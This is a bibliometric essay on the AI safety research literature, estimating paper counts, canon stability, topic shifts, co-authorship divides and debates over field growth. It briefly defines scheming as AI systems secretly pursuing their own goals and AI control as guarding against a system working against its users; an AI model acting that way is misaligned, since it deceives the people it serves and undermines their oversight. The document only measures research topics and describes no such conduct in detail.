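No journal or conference defines which papers count as AI safety, so anyone counting them has to choose a definition first. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, note that no peer-reviewed conference is devoted exclusively to AI safety.

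### Safety papers at the main conferences

One count used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. Based on its title and abstract, each paper was placed in one of four classes: AI safety, reliability and explainability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. The model labelled 2,328 papers (4.2%) as AI safety, which mainly meant misalignment and risks from the most advanced models.

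*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, November 2026) reports a second count, which uses a similar definition but covers ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Silva and Oduro made this count to find out whether safety research addresses harms to Black communities.

| Year | Safety papers at three conferences | Share of accepted papers | Safety papers at ten conferences | Share of accepted papers |
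|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | – | – |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 1,282 | 6.4% |
| 2026 | 999 | 8.3% | – | – |

The 2026 figure leaves out NeurIPS, the largest of the three conferences, which accepted 5,286 papers in 2025. If it accepts as many in 2026 and 8.3% of them are about safety, the year's total will be about 1,440 safety papers.

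Silva and Oduro used a language model to classify papers in two stages. The first stage kept every paper that might be about safety or ethics. The second used longer instructions to judge how central that concern was, and dropped papers that treated it as a side note. This reduced 3,172 possible safety papers to 2,182.

A model from a different family agreed with 98% of the first-stage decisions to keep or drop a paper. It agreed with 85% of the second-stage decisions, but much of that agreement could be due to chance, because most papers passed. The exact totals are less certain than the growth because the growth was similar whether measured before or after the second stage.

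The two counts show nearly the same shares, but this is weak evidence that the border is correct in either. Both used DeepSeek models and almost identical classes, so they could easily contain the same mistakes.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) defined the field differently. They searched papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model remove irrelevant papers. This left 2,874 papers with only safety keywords and 609 with both kinds.

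Roytburg and Miller's total is not far from Silva and Oduro's, but the papers are mostly different. Silva and Oduro found 1,882 of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers in their own data. They had classified only 27% of these as safety, with 31% as reliability and 32% as general machine learning. Roytburg and Miller had included work on robustness, uncertainty and the verification of AI systems, much of which has little to do with misalignment. The most-cited safety papers in the two collections could therefore be very different.

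The measured size of the literature also depends on the label used. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) counted 1,278 papers on "responsible AI" at leading conferences in 2024, more than twice the 580 safety papers that Silva and Oduro counted for that year.

### The broad count

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counts far more papers. ETO defines AI safety research as any research focused on making AI systems do their jobs with few harmful side effects in real-world conditions, including work on explainability, bias, resistance to noisy data and coordination between AI systems and people. It usually excludes research agendas, public policy and most work on privacy. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* lists algorithmic fairness, gender bias and data poisoning among the field's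 notable clusters.

ETO's analysts labelled a sample of articles by hand and used it to test simple rules, such as whether an article contained certain keywords. They kept the rules whose labels, relevant or irrelevant, were correct at least 74% of the time. ETO then used these rules to label a much larger set of articles, and trained a classifier on that set to recognise safety research. Because the classifier sometimes includes irrelevant articles, ETO describes its figures as estimates.

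The worldwide total follows from the figures for individual countries. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with at least one US author for 2019 to 2024, or 21% of the total. That gives

11,829 / 0.21 ≈ 56,300 articles,

or about 9,400 a year. Since the 21% is a rounded figure, the average could be anywhere from about 9,200 to 9,600. China's 6,772 articles, 12% of the total, give almost the same result. The most-cited tenth of articles provides a rougher check. US authors contributed to 1,643 of these, or 30%, which implies about 9,100 safety articles a year.

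Output in recent years is well above this average. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reported about 45,000 AI safety articles between 2018 and 2023, with annual output growing by 312% over that period. If growth was steady, output rose from about 3,300 articles in 2018 to about 13,600 in 2023. AI safety made up only about 2% of all AI research.

ETO's successive updates aren't consistent enough to form a single series. The earlier one counted about 13,500 articles by US authors (30% of 45,000) for 2018 to 2023. The later one counted only 11,829 for 2019 to 2024, although the field was growing. ETO's set of articles, its classifier or its author data must have changed between the two.

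### The predicted stability of the canon

Chu and Evans' comparison between fields gives a year-to-year rank correlation of 0.25 among the fifty most-cited papers at 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 at 100,000. If the relationship is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, the prediction for a field with *N* papers a year is

0.25 + 0.245 × log₁₀(*N*/1,000).

The table applies this formula to AI safety, to one of its subfields and to the wider literature around it. The size of the wider literature comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

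| Literature | Papers a year | Predicted rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and monitoring at ten conferences, 2025 | about 420 | 0.16 |
| Narrow count: safety papers at three conferences, 2026 | 999 | 0.25 |
| Broad count: ETO's average for 2019 to 2024 | about 9,400 | 0.49 |
| All machine-learning publications, 2024 | about 196,000 | 0.81 |

At 0.25, most leading papers would change places every year. At 0.49, the order would be steadier but still far from fixed, and at 0.81 it would hardly change. The 0.81 figure is the least reliable because few subjects in the 2021 data were that large.

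The estimate within fields predicts a change instead of a level. A tenfold increase in annual output adds about 0.09 to the rank correlation, so growth from 9 papers to 999 should add

0.09 × log₁₀(999/9) ≈ 0.18.

The broad count roughly quadrupled between 2018 and 2023, which should raise the correlation by only about 0.06. The narrow count therefore has a lower predicted correlation but a larger predicted rise.

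A rise of 0.18 would be hard to detect in a single field. The random error in a rank correlation among fifty papers is about 0.14 when the true correlation is low, and the error in the difference between two such correlations is about 0.2. A researcher comparing AI safety in 2019 and 2026 could easily miss the predicted rise or mistake noise for one. Chu and Evans' regression also leaves more than half of the variation in rank correlations unexplained, even after giving each subject its own baseline.

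The narrow count provides no starting value for 2019, because the three conferences together had accepted only 35 safety papers by the end of 2020, too few to fill a list of the top fifty. Three quarters of the 2,328 papers date from 2025 and 2026. Chu and Evans estimated the effect of growth mostly from established subjects that grew over decades, and the effect may differ in a field this new.

### Which papers compete for attention

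Which prediction applies depends on which papers compete for a researcher's attention. Chu and Evans used Web of Science subjects as fields. By that standard AI safety would not be a field, and most of its papers would belong to artificial intelligence, one of the ten largest subjects in their data. The prediction would then be a very stable canon, but for AI research in general.

The proposed mechanisms could operate at any of these levels. An interpretability researcher might follow a few hundred papers a year closely and have time to judge most new ideas on their merits. But if she also needs to keep up with new models and training methods, she faces a machine learning literature hundreds of times larger, and may have to rely on famous papers there.

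Co-authorship offers some evidence of where the communities divide. Roytburg and Miller found that, among authors with at least two papers in their data, 83% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. The broad count includes research on bias and fairness, so it probably combines groups that seldom work together, and its predicted correlation of about 0.5 may not describe any real community of readers. However, 51% of the same authors with at least two papers had written papers with both safety and ethics keywords, and people can read and cite researchers they never write with.

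### Missing work and new authors

The conference counts omit workshop papers, company reports, forum posts and preprints that no conference accepted. This matters more in AI safety than in most fields because, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh explain, researchers often discuss the latest safety work in preprints and on blogs. Their collection of 1,780 safety papers combined 383 from an earlier review with 1,397 gathered mainly from the websites of research organisations and individual researchers. They still left out blog posts, which usually lack the bibliographic details such a study needs.

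Some topics are nearly absent as a result. Research on AI control, which aims to prevent harm even if an AI system is working against its users, accounts for only 9 of the 2,328 papers at the three conferences and 2 of the 2,182 in Silva and Oduro's data. A list of leading papers drawn only from conferences could miss the works that control researchers use most.

The count also omits many rejected papers. The three conferences accept between 20% and 30% of submissions, so 999 accepted safety papers would imply about 3,300 to 5,000 submissions if safety papers are accepted at the usual rate. Some of these would be the same paper submitted twice, but many rejected papers remain online and compete for readers. Counting 4,000 papers a year under the same definition of safety would raise the predicted correlation from 0.25 to about 0.40.

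Most of the growth now comes from outside organisations dedicated to AI safety. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the three conferences had authors or funding from a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available full text, about 16%, did. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the search missed an estimated 10% of affiliations and covered only organisations on a prepared list.

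Many authors also write about safety only once. Of the 9,634 authors in Roytburg and Miller's data whose papers had only safety keywords, 1,233 (13%) had at least two papers. Some of the others may have been new to research, because the field was growing quickly.

If occasional authors know little of the safety literature, they may cite a few famous papers to show where their work belongs, which would make the canon more stable. They may also bring in work from other fields, as newcomers did in the life sciences after leading scientists died. Chu and Evans' curve can't distinguish these cases, because it measures field size by the number of papers, whether specialists or occasional authors wrote them.

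## Whether the AI safety literature is settling around a fixed canon

If AI safety research were settling around a fixed canon, the same papers would top its most-cited list every year. Researchers would present new papers as extensions of a few famous ones, and readers would overlook ideas that didn't fit. Based on field size alone, the list should still change a good deal, with a year-to-year rank correlation of about 0.25 for safety papers at the main conferences and 0.49 for the broad count. But these predictions come from other fields, and nobody appears to have measured how much AI safety's own most-cited list changes.

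The closest evidence is two snapshots of the literature. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) used citation links to identify eight groups containing 15,197 papers on robustness, interpretability and reward learning (in which a system learns what its goal should be). The two most-cited robustness papers, from 2014 and 2015, introduced adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail. In interpretability, a 2014 paper on visualising image-recognition networks had more than twice as many citations as the next most-cited paper.

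*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and picked influential examples by their citation counts in January 2024. Its two interpretability examples, both from 2018, do not include the 2014 paper. This may not reflect turnover, because both examples were already several years old when Toner and Acharya made their list. The two studies also defined the field differently, which could fully explain why their examples differ.

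### How to measure turnover

A direct test would start with a fixed set of safety papers, and the choice of set could determine the result. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes one candidate, a database of almost 4,000 papers. Its author started with about 350 papers, found about 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and kept roughly 3,000 that a language model judged to be about AI safety. Those 3,000 must cite the original 350 at least 9,000 times, an average of about 26 citations per original paper. The original papers would look like an established canon simply because the others were selected for citing them.

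Keyword searches could also make new vocabulary look like a new canon. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) analysed citations in research on reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Researchers had settled on the term "reward model" only recently, so the search had to include generic words such as "policy", at the risk of counting irrelevant papers. The results became too noisy after the first 300 papers for each year.

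Groups based on citation links also move. The map that Toner and Acharya used went through a major update before they published, and their eight groups no longer existed in the same form. The two conference counts avoid these problems, because a language model chose the papers from their titles and abstracts. With such a set, the test would have four steps:

1. For each year, collect the reference lists of that year's safety papers and count the citations to every earlier work, including forum posts and company reports.
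2. List the fifty most-cited works, calculate the rank correlation with the next year's list, and count the works that join or leave.
3. Repeat the calculation with equal numbers of papers. The three main conferences accepted 101 safety papers in 2023 and 744 in 2025, so the later list would be steadier by chance alone. Drawing 101 papers at random from each later year, many times over, would remove that advantage.
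4. Do the same for other machine-learning topics of similar size and age, to separate what is peculiar to AI safety from the general pace of the field.

Before the adjustment in step 3, a result of 0.3 for the main conferences would fit the prediction from field size, given the random error of about 0.14. Field size would not explain a result of 0.7, which would have to have another cause, such as funding or close social ties.

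The other two signs of ossification need separate checks. Researchers could measure what share of papers cite one of the ten most-cited works in their opening paragraph, and whether that share is rising. Experts could look for overlooked ideas by judging little-cited papers without seeing who wrote them.

Two groups of researchers considered using citations but chose co-authorship instead. Roytburg and Miller thought citations were too noisy a signal of how ideas spread. *What holds AI safety together*, a study by social science PhD students, avoids citations because their meaning is ambiguous and because it is hard to decide how to weight them by time in a fast-moving field of posts and preprints. The weighting problem matters less for measuring turnover, because each list is based on citations from a single year.

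### Topics that have risen and faded

Both conference counts sorted their safety papers by topic. The table shows some of the largest and smallest topics.

| Topic | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 127 |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 422 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 11 |
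| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 37 |
| All safety papers | 2,328 | 2,182 |

In the three-conference count, adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Work on dangerous-capability evaluations, monitoring and scheming (AI systems secretly pursuing their own goals) all grew from almost nothing. The change in leading topic suggests that the literature hasn't settled.

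The date of the change is uncertain, however. In Silva and Oduro's count of ten conferences, interpretability already led in 2020, with 19 of 34 papers. They classed robustness research on narrow models separately, as reliability, so their count leaves out many of the papers in the leading category of the three-conference count. The three-conference count also has only 105 safety papers from 2020 to 2022, so classifying a few dozen of them differently could change the order.

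Both counts also used topic lists drawn from recent research. Silva and Oduro adapted theirs partly from agendas published in 2025. Such lists will include topics that recently became popular but may leave out others that researchers gave up years ago, so the counts are likely to show new topics appearing and to miss some that disappeared.

One author's timeline of the field, with 323 events in 18 research directions from 2005 to June 2026, shows a longer shift from theory to experiments. Work on foundations and strategy, which includes agent foundations (the mathematical study of idealised agents), falls from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. Technical safety research rises to about 60%.

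These percentages are less reliable than they look. The first period has only nine events, of which six (67%) are foundational. The last has 82, excluding grants and other payments, of which about five (6%) are foundational. The number of foundational events therefore barely fell, even though the last period is much shorter. The author also collected recent events in far more detail than early ones, and warns that the counts measure what was recorded rather than how much happened.

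The timeline is more useful for showing what happens to research directions after they become less visible. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training models on people's judgements of their answers, began partly as safety research. Companies now use it routinely, and the timeline counts 1,777 papers on it and related methods in 2025, up from 25 in 2021. If safety researchers stopped citing the original RLHF papers because everyone knew the method, the canon would change even though nobody had replaced the ideas in those papers.

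Nor does a change of topic guarantee a change of canon. Interpretability could grow for years while its papers cited the same few works.

### Co-authors, funders and outsiders

In the largest study of who works with whom in AI safety and ethics, Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers and found that 83% of collaborations stay within one of the two groups. Among authors with at least two papers, 1,233 wrote only about safety and 1,003 wrote only about ethics. If these authors had chosen partners at random, about half of their collaborations would have stayed within a group.

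The labelling method accounts for some of the remaining gap. Roytburg and Miller labelled authors by their papers, and co-authors share at least one paper. Writing a safety paper together pushes both people towards the safety label, even if they met by chance. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels, but this breaks the link between sharing a paper and sharing a label, so it can't correct for the effect.

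They also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics. When they shuffled the labels, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network, not the divide between the two fields. When they removed the 100 best-connected authors, the top 1%'s share fell to zero, but it also did so in the randomised networks.

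A smaller result is better evidence that safety and ethics are separate. Chains of up to five co-authors connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. But this separation doesn't show that safety researchers ignore new ideas about safety.

*What holds AI safety together* examined 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025, hand-picked from reading lists, forums and the work of prominent researchers. More than 95% of the papers' 1,815 authors belonged to one connected network. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers but were less central in the network than leading universities, which suggests that the companies collaborate less with outsiders.

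The connections depended heavily on people who had listed more than one affiliation, who made up less than 10% of authors but over 60% of the most central ones. But an author needs at least two papers to list different affiliations on them, and authors with more papers tend to be more central anyway. The results also depend on which papers are included. One reader estimated that adding the output of research fellowships would bring the collection to 400 or 500 papers, many of them missing from the original list.

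Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues more broadly that safety researchers often share funders, offices and friends, which lets a few ideas dominate. It quotes Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Some language-processing researchers also complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability rediscover existing methods because they pay little attention to mainstream academic work.

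Insularity could plausibly lead safety researchers to rediscover existing methods. The complaint has some basis if safety papers seldom cite earlier language-processing work on the same methods. The article relies on interviews and examples rather than citation data, so it can't show how common the problem is. It also reports that Google DeepMind had just pulled back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work, so a popular direction can still lose a major supporter.

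Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) worry about a different barrier. They argue that presenting AI safety as mainly about human extinction may put off researchers who care about other harms. In their review, they found plenty of work on such harms, and the largest group of papers dealt with noisy or unusual data. They did not test whether the extinction framing keeps the researchers doing this work out of the community that uses the name "AI safety".

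Silva and Oduro found that almost 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics, while about 1% studied people and 0.4% audited a system. A field can be open to new techniques for testing models but much less open to other kinds of research.

In Silva and Oduro's data, agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, even though the number of these papers rose from six to about eight. The share fell because conferences accepted hundreds more papers on other topics. The decline is therefore a less clear case of a field closing off an older approach than it first seems. A newcomer is now much less likely to come across this work, which is close to what Chu and Evans mean by crowding, although a field can also expand into better questions.

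### Whether growth brings conformity or exploration

In a 2022 exchange, safety researchers debated the effects of growing their field. One participant estimated that only about 150 people then worked full-time on technical safety. The case for expansion was that the field had surprisingly few research agendas, and that more people would produce more of them, improving the odds that one was right. A field of 10,000 researchers could divide into hundreds of organisations, so they would not all need to work together.

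The opposing view was that adding people to a poorly defined problem seldom adds exploration. Most newcomers need mentors, structure and a community, so they have to fit in with existing work. Alignment research also has no rough measure of success, as start-ups have with money, so a large group would drift towards whatever was easy to count. Senior researchers were already busy with newcomers. On this account, the number of promising new agendas had fallen over the previous five years as the community grew.

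Another participant objected that research groups and agendas had multiplied. The sceptic agreed there were many new groups but thought nearly all their agendas were at least five years old. One example was eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model's answers to reflect the information it has learned. The sceptic considered it a new version of scalable oversight, the older problem of supervising systems whose work people can't easily check.

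The supporter of growth offered other explanations for a shortage of new agendas. Newcomers might defer too much to mentors, the first people in the field might have been unusually talented, or alignment might be so hard that joining an existing agenda was easier than starting one. Experienced researchers might also have become so pessimistic that every new idea looked bad. In that case, a count of "promising" agendas would fall even if the ideas were as good as before.

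Part of the disagreement comes from conflating total exploration with exploration per person. Suppose 150 researchers produce 15 new agendas in five years, and 1,500 researchers later produce 50. The field then produces more than three times as many agendas, although the average researcher produces a third as many. The case for growth depends only on the total rising. The sceptic claimed that the total had fallen, which is a stronger claim than a fall per person.

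Later events count against that bolder claim. Research on AI control, dangerous-capability evaluations and model organisms (models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the behaviour) expanded after the exchange. The timeline also lists 24 new organisations in 2024, the most of any year, though better records for recent years inflate that figure and new organisations need not have new ideas. Someone who regards eliciting latent knowledge as an old agenda could say the same of these directions, so the dispute can't be settled without agreeing on what counts as new.

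Conference topics give mixed evidence. Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training make up 72% of the papers in Silva and Oduro's count, which fits the worry about conformity. But interpretability's share fell from 56% in 2020 to about a third in 2025, as other topics grew faster. Even with only 34 papers in 2020, chance alone is unlikely to explain a fall that large.

The share of AI safety papers that mentioned harm to people or social groups barely changed as the field grew, from 10.6% in 2020–2022 to 11.3% in 2023–2025.

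*How hard a problem is alignment* supports the case for growth. It surveys the field's progress and dates much of it to the last four or five years, when the field was expanding. Large language models arrived in the same period and gave researchers far better systems to study, so the timing can't show whether the progress came from the additional people or the new models.

### Whether easy problems crowd out hard ones

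A related argument from 2024 is that AI safety has converged on problems that are easy to make progress on, whether or not solving them would prevent a disaster. On this view, researchers are like someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

Work on easier problems can take over a field through selection, even if every researcher is honest. One researcher takes on a hard problem, correctly sees after a few months that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for other work. Another chooses an easier problem, produces results, and gets more funding. According to this argument, many people also turn away from a hard problem within seconds of seeing no way to approach it, and later find reasons why the easier one matters.

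Selection could strongly favor easy problems. Suppose half of a group of newcomers choose hard problems and half choose easy ones, and that each year half of those working on hard problems leave, as do a tenth of those working on easy ones. After three years, 85% of those who remain are working on easy problems.

Growth weakens this selection effect. If the number of newcomers doubles every year and they too split evenly between easy and hard problems, only about 57% of the field is working on easy problems after three years, because most people are too new for selection to have affected them much. About three quarters of the safety papers at the three main conferences date from 2025 and 2026, so selection among established researchers can't explain much of the current mix, and for easy problems to dominate, newcomers would have to start on them.

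The argument's reason why they might is that the field recruits mainly through university student clubs, and few of the students have the technical background to make progress on the hardest problems. MATS, a large research training programme, disputed this in a reply. Only about 20% of participants in its last four or so programmes were undergraduates, and student groups ranked last among its six main sources of applicants. These figures cover only one programme, but it is an important route into the field.

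Other critics questioned whether anyone knows which problems are the hard ones. Leading theorists have published conflicting lists of them, so a researcher who insists on working on the "core" of alignment may spend years on the wrong problem. Some critics went further and argued that theory had little connection to reality until researchers began to experiment on real models, and that the move away from agent foundations was therefore a correction.

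Another reply drew on the history of AI. Many academics once dismissed larger language models as uninteresting, and some of the papers that now look most important drew little attention when they appeared. Interpretability's modest results might also turn out to matter later. The person who made the streetlight argument partly agreed, and thought interpretability could plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have.

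*PSA* similarly complains that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A reply estimates that a few hundred people do direct alignment work and expects many techniques for today's systems to remain useful for stronger ones. The disagreement is mostly about whether those techniques will carry over, and citation counts can't settle that.

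The heavy use of automated metrics is consistent with the streetlight argument, since these metrics make results easier to show. It is also consistent with researchers sensibly choosing questions they can test. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by following people who began on hard and easy problems and recording who left, who lost funding, and why. They would also need to record failed projects, which seldom lead to a paper. Several participants in the debate pointed out that publishing such failures would help others choose their problems.

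If selection favours easy problems, it would do so whether a field publishes 100 papers a year or 100,000. The result might look like ossification, but publishing fewer papers would not prevent it.

### Why the 2021 finding may not apply

Unlike the older subjects in Chu and Evans' data, AI safety has few old papers that could remain its most cited. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of research on giving AI systems human values, found that publication began in earnest only around 2015. The ranking of a young field's most-cited papers may change quickly just because none has had time to build a large lead. Such changes would not show that new papers will still be able to reach the top of the ranking as the field ages.

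Citations also miss much of the discussion on forums and blogs. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) collected 707 arXiv papers, 2,138 Alignment Forum posts, and 1,326 posts from blogs and personal websites. *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), another version of the same study, found several subfields emerging in parallel. It also noted that sharing ideas so quickly across so many places makes the field hard for newcomers to survey.

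Forums could weaken the overload mechanism, because an unknown author can get detailed replies within days without first attracting citations. But they could also make the problem harder to see, since readers with too many posts to choose from may rely on upvotes, familiar names or a mentor's advice. Adam Gleave, founder of the research organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before it begins. Applications to MATS rose roughly twentyfold in three years, so mentors there may now have more influence over which ideas newcomers take up than any highly cited paper has.

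If a few mentors set most newcomers' topics, their agendas might persist for years and serve as a canon, even if the most-cited papers changed every year. Researchers could check for this with a turnover test by sorting papers by the mentors or research groups their authors trained with, and measuring how long the topics in each set last.

The models that safety researchers study change quickly too. A study of how one model responds to attacks may be of little use two years later, when nobody uses that model. Old experimental papers should therefore drop out of the canon whatever the size of the field. This turnover would be weak evidence of progress, because researchers might repeat the same experiment on each new model and learn little. Papers that define problems or introduce methods should last longer, so any measure of turnover should count them separately from papers about particular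 models.

Where researchers do converge, they may have good reasons. *The Plan* (2022) reports approvingly that three theorists had arrived at roughly the same problem by early 2022, and calls this a standard hallmark of a "proto-paradigm", an early version of a shared framework. Agreement is more convincing when researchers reach it separately, which is harder to establish in AI safety because of the close ties within the field.

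Funding is another possible cause of convergence, but the available figures don't clearly support it. The timeline's author found only about $1 million in grants specifically for interpretability, the largest topic at conferences, and about $97 million for evaluations, mostly in 2024 and 2025. Yet dangerous-capability evaluations account for only 55 of the 2,328 conference papers. If grants determined what researchers published, we would expect more papers on evaluations than on interpretability. However, the grant figures leave out what AI companies spend on their own researchers, which may be the main source of funding for interpretability, and the paper count leaves out many evaluations that appear in company or government reports instead.

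Researchers could study this through Google DeepMind's partial withdrawal from mechanistic interpretability, much as they used the deaths of leading scientists in biology. If the topic depended on the company's support, its former collaborators should publish fewer papers on it, and outsiders may bring in different ideas and sources. If researchers converged on interpretability because it works, they should keep publishing on it and citing much the same papers.
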